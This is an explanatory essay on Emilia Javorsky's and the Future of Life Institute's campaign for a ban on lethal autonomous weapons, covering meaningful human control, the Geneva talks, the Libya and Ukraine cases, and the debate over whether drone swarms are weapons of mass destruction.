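# Emilia Javorsky's Campaign Against Lethal Autonomous Weapons

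## Emilia Javorsky, the Future of Life Institute and the weapons at issue

Emilia Javorsky is a physician and scientist who has argued since at least 2019 for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack human targets without further human decision. Javorsky came to public notice on the subject as the founder of Scientists Against Inhumane Weapons, and soon took it up at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that has worked since 2014 on large-scale risks from powerful technologies. FLI wanted a legally binding treaty requiring that humans make any decision to kill a person. More recently, it has asked for a ban on some autonomous weapons and rules for the rest.

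The campaign has always had several public advocates. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded FLI, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and long-time ally of the institute, spoke for it before Javorsky joined. Anna Hehir has led FLI's work on these weapons in recent years. They do not all make the same claims, and some FLI publications carry none of their names.

### Javorsky's career and role at FLI

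Javorsky has a medical degree from the University of Massachusetts and did postdoctoral research at Massachusetts General Hospital, according to Long Now Boston's *Emilia Javorsky*. Much of her career since then has been in medical technology. She mentors inventors at Harvard's Wyss Institute, whose profile of her, *Emilia Javorsky, M.D., M.P.H*, lists her role as chief scientific officer of Sundaily until the company's sale in 2020, and a patent application for a coolant that reduces fat tissue.

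Javorsky has called her background "slightly atypical" for arms control. On a 2019 year-end podcast with FLI's staff, *Existential Hope in 2020 and Beyond with the FLI Team*, she linked medicine and war, saying both raise the question of how to use AI where lives depend on the decision.

When FLI interviewed Javorsky for *Why Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons?* in April 2019, it introduced her as a physician, a scientist and the founder of Scientists Against Inhumane Weapons, and mentioned no post at FLI. She also gave Scientists Against Inhumane Weapons as her affiliation on an editorial in the medical journal *BMJ* that year. By 28 December she was describing her work at FLI as education and advocacy on lethal autonomous weapons, so she joined between April and that date.

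Javorsky continued to work on the subject for at least two years. In June 2021 she, Russell, Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, like Tegmark a physicist and FLI co-founder, published "Lethal Autonomous Weapons Exist; They Must Be Banned" in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Stuart Russell Publishes Articles on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2021). That December, Will Jones wrote in *FLI December 2021 Newsletter* (2021) that she led the institute's policy and advocacy on these weapons. She shared this work with Mark Brakel, FLI's Director of European Policy, who represented the institute at the UN conference in Geneva while she gave interviews to the BBC, according to the same newsletter.

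The handover to Hehir is harder to date, but it probably came around the end of 2022. Hehir had worked for the Australian foreign ministry and the UN's disarmament office before becoming FLI's programme manager for autonomous weapons, and the entry for Hehir in FLI's *Archives* dates from November 2022. In February 2023 Brakel and Hehir hosted FLI's panel at a summit on military AI in The Hague, and by April 2024 Hehir was giving interviews as the institute's autonomous weapons lead. Javorsky still attended a panel at a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in 2024. In 2026 FLI's *Our people* listed Hehir as Head of Military AI Governance and Javorsky as director of a separate Futures Program, where her recent work includes an essay disputing the claim that superintelligence will cure cancer.

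*FLI's Position on Autonomous Weapons* (Jones, 2020) set out the institute's official view in June 2020, while Javorsky was in the role. Her colleague Taylor Jones signed it and she did not, though she may well have contributed, since this was her field at the institute.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A drone is a semi-autonomous weapon if it fires only when a pilot watching its video feed approves that particular strike. It may fly its own route and keep its camera locked on a moving truck, but the pilot decides whether to hit the truck. A drone of the same make is a lethal autonomous weapon if someone launches it with a description of the people it is to kill (a set of faces, say, or anyone holding a rifle) and an area to search, and it then kills whoever fits the description without anyone looking at those people first.

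The two drones can have identical hardware. They differ in their software and in the point at which human judgment stops. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German political foundation, divides an attack into five steps: find, fix, track, select and engage. Missile defence systems have handled the first three by themselves for years. The piloted drone might do the same, while its pilot keeps the last two. The searching drone does all five. Taylor Jones acknowledged that it is also attractive to militaries because, with no radio link to a pilot, it has a longer range and an enemy cannot stop it by jamming the signal.

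It is unclear what it means for a weapon to "select" a target. CNAS (2021), a Washington defence think tank, traces weapons that finish an attack on their own back to the Second World War. In 1945 the US Navy used a glide bomb, the Bat, that steered itself onto ships by radar. Few people would call the Bat a killer robot, because its crew had picked the target before releasing it. But the person who launched the searching drone also picked a profile and an area. Such choices can range from "that ship" through "any warship in this strait" to "anyone in this town who looks like a fighter", and a government that wants to keep its options open can claim that a human made the choice in every case.

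FLI replies that the decision to kill a particular person is what matters. Ariel Conn (2018), in *About the LAWS Pledge*, defined lethal autonomous weapons as those that can identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision to authorise the killing. This definition clearly includes the searching drone and excludes the piloted one. The Bat is a less clear case because its crew authorised an attack on a ship, and therefore on the people aboard.

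FLI's wording has changed, however. The open letter it published in 2015 covered weapons that attack "targets" without human intervention. Conn's version, in 2018, covered only the killing of people. Taylor Jones's, in 2020, covered weapons that act without "meaningful human control". That phrase brings in some weapons that have a person in the loop, if the person's part is a formality, but it also makes the definition depend on a term whose meaning states still dispute.

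### The military AI that FLI accepts

FLI accepts some military uses of AI. In 2020 it approved of missile defence, software that supports human decisions, and AI that helps soldiers tell legitimate targets from other people. Taylor Jones granted that this last use could reduce civilian deaths. FLI also raised no concern about automated take-off, landing and refuelling, or about bomb disposal robots. Jones exempted the uses closest to combat because either the target is an object, such as an incoming missile, or a human keeps control of the attack.

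Missile defence is the hardest of these exemptions to justify, because air defences also shoot at aircraft with people in them. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems that looked more closely at four involved in failures, argued that decades of use have made a reduced role for the operator seem normal, though militaries never stated this as a principle. The researchers think this undermines the attempt to write human control into law. This doesn't mean FLI should oppose missile defence, since shooting down a rocket is still very different from hunting a person. But calling a system "defensive" is not enough to justify exempting it, and the exemption has to rest more on the second of Jones's grounds than on the first.

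### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36, according to FLI's *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate*, and much of the diplomatic argument is now about it. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, state the requirement that every weapon, autonomous or not, must stay under such control for its use to be ethical and lawful. Taylor Jones conceded that the definition was still under discussion, and offered only one point of common ground, that a human decision must be part of any decision to take a life.

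The word "meaningful" is needed because a person can approve attacks without really controlling them. If the pilot in the earlier drone example had to watch forty drones, each sending a picture and allowing four seconds to approve or refuse, a human would still be in the loop and press the button, but it would be odd to say that this person controlled the attacks. People also tend to defer to machines, especially in emergencies, a habit psychologists call automation bias. FLI listed this worry among its arguments for a ban in 2019. Approval from a tired operator who nearly always agrees with the software is a weak check on it.

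So ban supporters have tried to say what else control requires. UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, cites two conditions that are widely recognized in the international talks. People must control how long and over what area the weapon operates, and they must understand its target profile, the set of signals that will cause it to use force.

A weapon could meet both conditions with nobody watching it at the moment of attack. For example, a munition might search for tanks for twenty minutes over a stretch of desert that the commander knows to be free of civilians. The commander would have exercised real judgment, but before the attack. A strict reading of human control, on which a person must approve each attack, would forbid this weapon, while a looser reading, on which a person sets tight limits in advance, would allow it.

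FLI now leans towards the looser reading for weapons aimed at objects but rejects it for weapons aimed at people. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems*, it calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target humans, are highly unpredictable or escape meaningful control, and for regulation of the others. A practical reason for treating people differently is that a soldier can surrender in two seconds and still match the target profile, whereas a tank will still be a tank after twenty minutes.

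The law of war already limits what a commander may hand over to a machine, since someone has to judge whether a target is military and whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. But it does not settle how much human control those judgments need. The International Committee of the Red Cross, whose view Taylor Jones relied on, sees gaps in how the law defines that control, and those gaps are a large part of FLI's case for a new treaty.

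### The forum in Geneva

States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts or prohibits particular kinds of arms. It has 128 member states, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). A Review Conference of the members formalised the talks in December 2016, and since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts has done the detailed work. The Group is a meeting of government delegations that can only recommend; the member states decide. Both work by consensus, so one state can block a decision that the other 127 support. Taylor Jones expected "incremental progress at best" from such a forum. Hehir was blunter in an interview for Axios' *Anna Hehir*, accusing Russia and some other military states of holding the talks hostage, and wanted to move the issue to the UN General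 Assembly, where a two-thirds majority would be enough. However, a treaty binds only the states that join it, so a state that would have blocked the text in Geneva can stay out.

### The campaign before Javorsky

FLI had been campaigning against autonomous weapons for about four years when Javorsky joined. Its first big effort was the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which AI and robotics researchers launched at an international AI conference in July of that year. *Elon Musk joins the call for a ban on autonomous weapons* (Huddleston, 2015) led with the letter's most famous signatory. The letter now has 34,378 signatures, not all of them from researchers.

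Its signatories drew a line much like the one between the two drones. They counted armed quadcopters that search for people meeting set criteria as autonomous weapons, but not cruise missiles or drones whose human pilots make all the targeting decisions. They thought autonomous weapons would be feasible "within years, not decades". Their main argument was that if one major power pushed ahead, others would follow in an arms race, and because the weapons need no rare materials, they would become cheap and end up with terrorists and dictators. The signatories also had a professional interest, and said openly that they feared a public backlash against AI as a whole. They asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which is narrower than a ban on autonomy and leaves "offensive" and "meaningful" undefined.

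By 2018 governments had not acted on the letter's request, and FLI, which had meanwhile released a short film, *Slaughterbots*, to dramatise the danger, turned to the people who might build the weapons. Tegmark announced a pledge in Stockholm on 18 July 2018. Fortune (2018) reported that signatories promised not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, or to support anyone else's efforts to do so. At launch they included over 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90, among them Google DeepMind and its head, Demis Hassabis. The pledge went further than the letter because it needed no government's agreement, but it relied entirely on signatories keeping their word.

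By Conn's count, 26 countries, including China, supported some kind of ban by then. At the launch, Tegmark, a physicist, called weapons that autonomously decide to kill people "as disgusting and destabilizing as bioweapons" and wanted the world to deal with them in the same way. Doctors, who had campaigned against biological weapons, joined in the following spring with their own open letter.

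## Why Javorsky wants the weapons banned

Javorsky set out her case in the spring of 2019. On 13 March she launched an open letter from the global health community calling for an international ban. Twelve days later she asked readers of the *BMJ* to join the campaign in *Lethal autonomous weapons*, written with Tegmark and Ira Helfand, then co-president of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War. In April Ariel Conn interviewed her for the Future of Life Institute podcast, which Conn put together at the UN talks in Geneva.

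Javorsky's arguments in these three texts concern medical ethics, legal responsibility, the governance of AI and the need to act before the weapons exist. On the podcast, she said the idea of weapons picking out groups of people at scale moved her most, and she tied it to her claim that lethal autonomous weapons are weapons of mass destruction.

### The appeal to doctors

Javorsky and colleagues complained that the medical community had been "conspicuously absent" from the debate, although the World Medical Association and the American Medical Association both want total bans on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Helfand's organisation, together with nurses, public health bodies and the Red Cross, had helped bring about the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons by describing what nuclear war would do to people. Javorsky hoped for something similar with autonomous weapons. She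 thought doctors were silent mainly because they hadn't heard of the issue, and she counted anyone whose first principle is to do no harm as part of the health community.

The letter, which the Future of Life Institute hosts, has only 276 signatures, compared with more than 34,000 for the AI researchers' letter of 2015. Physicians for Social Responsibility also signed as an organisation. Its signature should count for more than one doctor's, but it is the American arm of Helfand's group, so it was not a new supporter.

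Javorsky's main argument to doctors started from an American Medical Association policy. In 2018 the association adopted the term "augmented intelligence" to emphasize that AI should work with doctors without replacing their judgment. Javorsky argued that because killing a person is at least as grave as treating one, anyone who insists on human judgment in medicine should also insist on it in war. She found it "quite absurd" that the two discussions had remained separate.

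Critics can answer that medicine and war have opposite purposes. The rule about human judgment in medicine exists for the benefit of the patient, whom the doctor has a duty to care for, but a soldier has no such duty to an enemy fighter and may lawfully kill him in his sleep, so it is hard to see why that fighter should be entitled to a human decision. This is a good reply to the slogan "do no harm", which would rule out rifles as well as autonomous weapons. It is a weaker reply to the analogy with medicine, because the law of war protects some of the people a weapon may encounter, including civilians, the wounded and anyone surrendering. Someone has to judge whether a particular person is protected, often on poor information, and doctors know a lot about how such judgments go wrong.

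A bigger problem is the reason Javorsky and her co-authors gave for the medical rule. They said that human decision makers take account of ambiguity, anomalies, weak data and context, and so avoid biases that harm patients. This reason depends on humans performing better than machines. If a machine one day made fewer mistakes than the doctor, the reason would no longer hold for medicine or for weapons. The open letter gives a reason that does not depend on performance, that "we should never cede the decision to take a human life to algorithms". But this is the claim a critic doubts, and the comparison with medicine doesn't support it.

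### Could machines kill fewer civilians?

Machines may perform better than soldiers. Heller (2023), a professor of international law and security in Copenhagen who also advises the International Criminal Court's prosecutor on war crimes, accuses critics of comparing autonomous weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls fear and anger. Decades of psychological research show that real soldiers do none of this reliably. Heller concludes that it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the law of war better than people ever have. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful executions, had already noted in a 2013 report, reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, that states might even have a duty to use such machines if they did better than people.

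Heller (2025) put the claim more carefully in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, arguing that an army may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if the weapon would comply with the law at least as well as soldiers would. He expects weapons to meet this standard fairly soon in the air and at sea, but thinks that in close fighting in dense cities it could take decades or never happen.

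Heller has two good arguments for optimism. First, a machine can train on far more situations than a recruit can, and no exercise can realistically reproduce the fear of death, a major cause of soldiers' mistakes. Second, much of the law depends on things anyone can see. A soldier who raises his hands or waves a white flag is surrendering, whatever he privately intends, so spotting a surrender mostly requires recognising objects. Heller allows for exceptions, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

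Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, criticized his evidence. One of his accuracy figures, 94.78% for object recognition, came from a company's own material. Another, "nearly 95%" for spotting weapons, came from a promotional video for a product that looks for concealed guns in shopping malls and hotels. They also noted that in the Pentagon's AI targeting program, Project Maven, a person still approves each target but may approve as many as 80 in an hour, so the software's benefit is speed.

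Even with a genuine 95% accuracy rate, a weapon could select more civilians than fighters. Suppose a drone searches a town of 10,000 people, of whom 100 are fighters, and its software classifies 95% of fighters and 95% of civilians correctly. It would identify 95 fighters and 495 civilians as targets. The same problem applies to soldiers, and Heller lists the neglect of such base rates among human failings. We can't easily say whether soldiers or software would do better, because the data on human accuracy are poor. Bo, another critic in the same exchange, objected that there are no proper statistics on human targeting errors. Heller accepted the concern as legitimate, but he thinks psychological experiments and records of how accurately soldiers shoot fill much of the gap.

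Some of the evidence against Heller is also becoming dated. Schwarz and Renic cited AI's mixed results in health care, including the failure of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which long predates the current generation of AI. Heller is probably right that autonomous weapons will improve faster than soldiers.

Heller's argument still has two difficulties. First, accuracy protects civilians only when whoever launches the weapon wants to protect them. Many of Javorsky's fears are about people who don't, such as terrorists and despots, and better recognition would make the weapon more useful to such people. Second, Heller puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon, but he also leaves the legal review to that state. He says autonomous weapons may be unfit for city fighting for decades, so a treaty that kept them out of cities today would prohibit little that he thinks armies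 are entitled to do.

A permanent ban, however, would eventually lead to more civilian deaths if Heller is right about the long run, and Javorsky did not discuss that possibility in 2019. Schwarz and Renic would oppose even an accurate machine because, they argue, it can't understand what it means to kill someone. Heller finds that position ethically troubling, since it could mean more dead civilians for the sake of a principle. The "never" in Javorsky's letter puts her on the side of Schwarz and Renic, however capable the machines become.

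### Who answers for a wrongful death

Javorsky and colleagues warned that autonomous weapons could kill civilians by mistake with "no clarity around responsibility". To punish an unlawful killing, a court looks for the person who decided on it and asks what that person knew and intended. If software picked the victim, nobody made that decision, and there may be nobody to punish. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch went further on the podcast, saying that no human would answer for a war crime.

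But somebody launched the weapon, and Heller stresses that a person also programs it and decides what kinds of people and objects it will attack. Fortune (2023) reported that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants new law but also insists that commanders and operators keep their legal obligations.

A case from this summer helps show how much of a gap in responsibility remains. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone under full AI guidance flew at propane tanks at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall before reaching them, and killed three civilians. *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* (Yildirim, 2026) describes the attack, first reported by the New York Times, as possibly the first of its kind in the war. If the petrol station was not a lawful target, whoever ordered the attack is responsible, regardless of the drone's autonomy. If it was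 a lawful target, the question is whether the commander should have expected excessive harm to civilians, as it would be for a missile or a shell.

The gap in responsibility is limited to cases where a commander takes reasonable care and the software then does something nobody foresaw. According to Fortune, current law does not clearly require commanders to understand what will trigger their weapons or to limit the area and time of an attack. A treaty could impose both duties without banning anything, so the argument from responsibility supports strict rules at least as well as a ban. The Zaporizhzhia drone was aiming at an object, so a ban on weapons that target people would not have covered it, while a rule about area and time might have.

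### A test case for governing AI

Javorsky also thought that the decision about weapons would affect the rest of AI. She told the Future of Life Institute podcast that if the world couldn't agree that machines should not decide who lives and who dies, she was not sure how optimistic to be about AI in medicine, self-driving cars or the justice system. Conn, the host, made a more technical version of the argument, saying that AI researchers already struggle to build systems that treat people of different cultures and values fairly. Conn doubted that they could settle such questions if they couldn't settle the one about killing.

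The argument rests on the assumption that autonomous weapons are the easy case. Politically, they are one of the hardest, though they may be easy morally, because a ban would require rival armies to give up an advantage while each suspects the others of cheating. Most of Javorsky's examples don't require rivals to cooperate. A government can set safety rules for self-driving cars or medical software without any other country's consent, so failure to ban the weapons would be weak evidence about those cases. It would be stronger evidence about problems that do require rivals to hold back together, such as limiting the most powerful AI systems, and a weapons treaty would be useful practice for solving them.

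Javorsky also gave the AI community a more self-interested reason to care. She expected that without a stigma on its worst uses, AI would provoke a public backlash strong enough to block the good ones. The signatories of the 2015 letter had the same worry. Neither she nor they offered much evidence for this forecast about public opinion.

### Acting before the weapons exist

Javorsky argued that it is better to prevent a weapon than to try to get rid of it later, just as doctors would rather prevent a disease than treat it. Once an army has a weapon, companies have contracts to make it, a lobby defends it, and the military comes to depend on it. Her example was nuclear weapons. She expected autonomous weapons to be even harder to get rid of, because they would be cheap and easy to make in large numbers. But in April 2019 she believed the arms race had not yet started. She gave governments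 "maybe a few months to a year" and wanted them to agree "by the end of this year" that the weapons should never exist.

Human Rights Watch has pointed to a precedent for banning a weapon early, the binding protocol that states used in the 1990s to prohibit blinding lasers pre-emptively. The other bans that Javorsky mentioned fit her argument less well. Armies had used chemical weapons and landmines for decades before treaties banned them, so it is evidently possible to remove weapons already in use, if slowly.

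Those bans also create a problem for her appeal to doctors. She said that the medical community helped win them by showing what the weapons had done to people. Doctors had no comparable evidence about autonomous weapons yet, and a campaign for prevention can't wait for it, because it has to succeed before there are victims.

The year ended without the agreement she wanted.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

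In June 2021 Javorsky, Russell, Aguirre and Tegmark wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* that the "red line of autonomous targeting of humans has now been crossed," a statement Tangermann quotes in *Academics*. They cited a UN report on the civil war in Libya, where, according to Gadgets 360, they said a lethal autonomous weapon was first documented in use. The fighting it described began in late March 2020, about three months after Javorsky's deadline.

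The weapon was the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that weighs about 7 kg and attacks by diving into its target. An operator can fly it, or it can steer itself using machine vision. Its manufacturer, STM, advertises that the drone uses machine learning against targets including people.

The UN panel's wording, which Rešlová reprints, is less definite than the article. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down and attacked retreating troops and supply convoys. It did report that forces allied to Libya's UN-backed government had autonomous weapons in the field, and that these "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

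The panel did not report that a Kargu-2 selected and killed a person on its own. A drone that needs no link to an operator may still have one, and the "or" leaves open which machines made which attacks. The panel mentioned "significant casualties", which The Verge took in 2021 to mean the retreating troops, but in the panel's text the phrase seems to refer to the troops' Pantsir air defence systems. Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, told The Verge that the Kargu-2 could work autonomously but that "we don't necessarily know if it was" doing so. He also noted that long-range missiles and howitzers were used in the same fighting, which makes it harder to tell what caused any one death. The drone analyst Zak Kallenborn thought the panel "heavily implies" autonomous use. UNIDIR's *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*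 called it "impossible to say" whether the world had crossed the threshold.

More information might not have settled the matter. Kallenborn observed that a Kargu-2 attacking on its own looks exactly like one controlled by a pilot. The difference is in the software, which was usually destroyed when the drone exploded.

The *IEEE Spectrum* article therefore made two claims. The one in its title, that lethal autonomous weapons exist, requires only a machine with the capability, and the evidence for that was fairly good. The claim about the red line is stronger because it requires an actual attack, and in making it the four went beyond what the panel had written. FLI has kept repeating the stronger claim in material without Javorsky's name. Its *Real-Life Technologies that Prove Autonomous Weapons are Already Here* describes the Libyan strike as having no known humans "in the loop", which the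 panel never said.

Clearer evidence came from Ukraine five years after the article. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone-maker, told New Scientist in June 2026 about a test near Bakhmut two years earlier. Ten quadcopters flew to the front with instructions to destroy whatever they found, and two Russian soldiers died, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). Nobody watched the drones choose their targets, but piloted drones found the bodies afterwards, according to InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026). The account comes from a manufacturer with a commercial interest, but it is much more specific than anything in the Libya report. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) judged that, if confirmed, this would be the first publicly reported use of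 fully autonomous drones against people in combat, so it did not count the Libya case.

### The case for a ban after 2021

In 2019 Javorsky said that she could see no way to make the weapons "unexist" once they were here. Two years later she and her co-authors conceded that the time for a pre-emptive treaty had passed, but wrote that it "may not be too late" to put the genie back in the bottle. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the aim had changed. Although a ban could no longer keep the weapons from being invented, it could still stop armies from using them on people, and perhaps stop companies from making them by the million.

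The four had a strong ally in this narrower aim. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and for limits on the rest. It told states that armies mostly used such weapons against military objects, for short periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. Most armies could therefore follow such a treaty by continuing roughly as they were, which would make it much easier to accept than disarmament. That would be true only if practice stayed the same, and the Red Cross warned in the same statement that military interest was moving towards more targets, larger areas and cities.

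Javorsky's account of how weapons become entrenched has proved more accurate than her deadline. Ukraine's rules still forbid fully autonomous targeting in the last stage of an attack, and a Ukrainian commander says his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems. But Kokhanovskyy wants the rules changed. He is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, which for now need a human only at the final step.

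## Whether autonomous weapons are weapons of mass destruction

On the Future of Life Institute podcast in April 2019, Javorsky claimed that lethal autonomous weapons belong with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as weapons of mass destruction. The reason given in the health community's letter, which the institute hosts, is that these weapons are cheap and easy to mass-produce, so they would enable "very few to kill very many".

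Javorsky did not always use the label "weapons of mass destruction." In the *BMJ* that spring, she and her colleagues warned of rapid, cheap production and black markets without using it. In FLI's 2020 position paper, Taylor Jones applied the label to small, inexpensive drones rather than to all autonomous weapons.

Javorsky was moved most by the idea that autonomous weapons could "selectively target groups of people at scale", using software that picks out victims by their faces, their communities or where they live. She said medicine was already struggling with unintended biases, and with these weapons somebody would choose the bias on purpose. Conn added that even a loyal soldier might refuse to take part in ethnic cleansing, while a weapon does whatever it was programmed to do.

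### How autonomy could let a few people kill many

Russell explains the danger using the computing term "scalable." A service is scalable if a thousand times as much hardware can do a thousand times as much work, which is how Google answers billions of searches a day without employing billions of people. Remotely piloted drones don't scale like this, because each one needs somebody's attention. In Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms and the Riskiest Aspects* (2021), a podcast that Javorsky introduced, Russell said he had heard of crews of up to 15 people for one large military drone. Kallenborn, a drone analyst, said that a security guard can watch 50 video feeds of empty corridors but could not follow 50 drones through a battle. Once drones choose their own targets, the supply of people no longer limits how many can attack at once.

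In *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, Aguirre defines a weapon of mass destruction as one that a single person, with very little support, can use to kill many people directly. Guns and tanks don't qualify because the deaths they cause rise roughly with the number of people using them. Aguirre guessed that a small killer drone might cost $100 in mass production. If half the drones fail and delivery doubles the cost, each death would cost $400, and killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million.

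In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Russell describes a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish that carries three grams of explosive, with a million of them in one shipping container. The explosive charge is realistic, since Swiss government researchers tested one of that size on a model head in 2018 and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive. A million drones would be a tight fit, because a forty-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres, which leaves about 67 cubic centimetres for each drone and no room for packaging or a launcher.

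An example with invented numbers shows what autonomy changes. Suppose someone sends 10,000 drones into a city, half of them reach a person, and half of those kill. The attack kills 2,500 people. If every drone needs a pilot and they all fly together, it takes 10,000 pilots. Instead, 100 pilots could each fly ten drones a day for ten days, but by the second day people would be sheltering or leaving and the defenders would be looking for the pilots. Autonomous drones could carry out the whole attack in an hour with no pilots.

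They would still need other workers. If it takes five minutes to unpack, arm and launch a drone, 10,000 drones need about 830 hours of work, or roughly 100 people for a day. "Very few" people could do this only if they also automated the launch, and someone would still have to build the drones.

Defences reduce deaths in proportion to the number of drones they stop. The table below uses the same assumption that half of the drones that reach someone kill, and a price of $500 per drone, which *Drone WMDs Don’t Need Any New Technology* gives for the explosive-carrying drones of recent wars.

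| Share of drones that reach someone | Deaths from 10,000 drones | Drones needed for 2,500 deaths | Cost of those drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | 10,000 | $5 million |
| 20% | 1,000 | 25,000 | $12.5 million |
| 5% | 250 | 100,000 | $50 million |
| 1% | 50 | 500,000 | $250 million |

A defence that lets through only 5% of the drones cuts the deaths to 250, but an attacker could bring them back to 2,500 with ten times as many drones, for $50 million. Most states could afford that, but most armed groups could not. These figures also depend on the drones failing independently, which they may not do if they all run the same software. A single flaw, or a trick that the defenders discover, could then stop nearly all of them.

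### The UN's definition

In 1948, a UN commission settled the usual definition of weapons of mass destruction. It covers atomic, radioactive, and lethal chemical and biological weapons, as well as any future weapon with a destructive effect comparable to any of these. The category can therefore include new weapons, as Kallenborn points out to people who think it means only those four types.

Whether drones qualify depends on which weapon they have to match. The Iraqi chemical attack on Halabja in 1988 killed up to 5,000 people, and the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed about a dozen, so the 2,500 deaths in the example would be comparable with chemical weapons. The atomic bomb is a much harder standard. The Hiroshima bomb killed perhaps 140,000 people by the end of 1945, and matching that would take 560,000 drones at the example's rates. Kallenborn thinks a swarm of a million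 might match the bombs of 1945, but he accepts that no swarm would approach the largest hydrogen bombs. Russell replies that killing is not the only measure, because a swarm could control a city the size of New York by killing a small fraction of its people and threatening the rest, while leaving the buildings standing.

Autonomous weapons are also hard to classify as weapons of mass destruction because one small drone can kill only one person or a few, whereas one atomic bomb qualifies by itself. The label has to apply to a swarm or stockpile, and there is no obvious number of drones at which it should start to apply. Russell sees this as part of the danger, since a conflict could grow from ten deaths to 100,000 without anyone crossing a recognisable threshold. He is probably right, but the lack of a clear threshold also makes the category hard to write into law.

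Kallenborn's version of the claim is narrower than Javorsky's, covering only armed, fully autonomous swarms, whose drones share information and act together. He argues that such swarms have the two basic properties of traditional weapons of mass destruction: they can do a great deal of harm, and their users can't control that harm. One drone's mistake could spread to 10,000 others, and simple rules that work well for each drone could combine into behaviour that nobody planned.

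Javorsky feared almost the reverse, a weapon that kills exactly the people its owner has chosen. Kallenborn also sees a danger in precision. He says armies gave up chemical and biological weapons partly because the weapons might harm their own side or spread to civilians, and that drones that delivered these agents precisely would remove that reason for restraint.

Both fears can be justified, because they concern different users. The Future of Life Institute's 2019 list of arguments mentioned targeting by perceived ethnicity, dress, and place of residence or worship. Software will probably often misidentify ethnicity, and a careful army could not lawfully accept those mistakes. Someone carrying out ethnic cleansing might not care about them, and targeting everyone in a neighbourhood requires little more than a map. Javorsky's point about selection therefore holds even if the comparison with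 nuclear weapons fails. An attack that killed 300 people because of where they worshipped would be an atrocity, though far smaller than Hiroshima.

### The argument over *Slaughterbots*

The best-known version of the mass-destruction claim is *Slaughterbots*, a film that FLI funded and Russell helped make. It premiered at the UN talks in November 2017. In it, a fictional chief executive demonstrates palm-sized drones that recognise a face and fire a small charge into the skull, and boasts that a $25 million order could kill half a city. Unknown attackers then use the drones against members of Congress and student activists. At Aguirre's later estimate of $400 per death, a $25 million order would kill 62,500 people, half the population of a city of 125,000.

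Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, replied a month later in *IEEE Spectrum*. In CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), he called the film effective propaganda but a miserable failure as an argument for a ban. He accepted that the technology was feasible but rejected four other assumptions, quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018): that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defences existed, that governments could not keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks. He wrote that even chicken wire could defeat the drones in the film.

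Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark replied in the same magazine in January 2018 with "Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'". They still found it plausible that autonomous weapons could become scalable weapons of mass destruction, and they thought the historical record contradicted Scharre's view that a ban would be ineffective. Scharre (2018) closed the exchange with *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*. He predicted that armed groups would carry out larger drone attacks, with more autonomy and eventually swarming, but not on a scale that would justify calling the drones weapons of mass destruction. He and his critics agreed on what was technically feasible, according to CNAS (2018); much of their disagreement was about politics and how institutions would react.

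The two sides have fairly similar views on homemade weapons. Russell doesn't expect a treaty to stop people from making a few dozen autonomous drones, and he thinks an attack with them might kill ten times as many people as a typical truck bomb. But he says wiping out a city would require industrial production. The main disagreement is about what happens after states have built the factories. Scharre expects governments to keep most of the weapons away from terrorists. Russell points to the 75 million Kalashnikovs in private hands and expects small drones to spread through the same arms markets. Kallenborn agrees with Russell about quadcopters, but thinks swarms combining tanks, artillery and other advanced systems would be much harder to acquire.

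Russell's comparison fits small drones, which are cheap, portable and useful to almost any fighter. But shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles are also portable and useful, and far fewer of them have reached armed groups, partly because states guard them more closely. Scharre's argument requires only that governments prevent leaks of tens of thousands of weapons, even if some smaller leaks occur.

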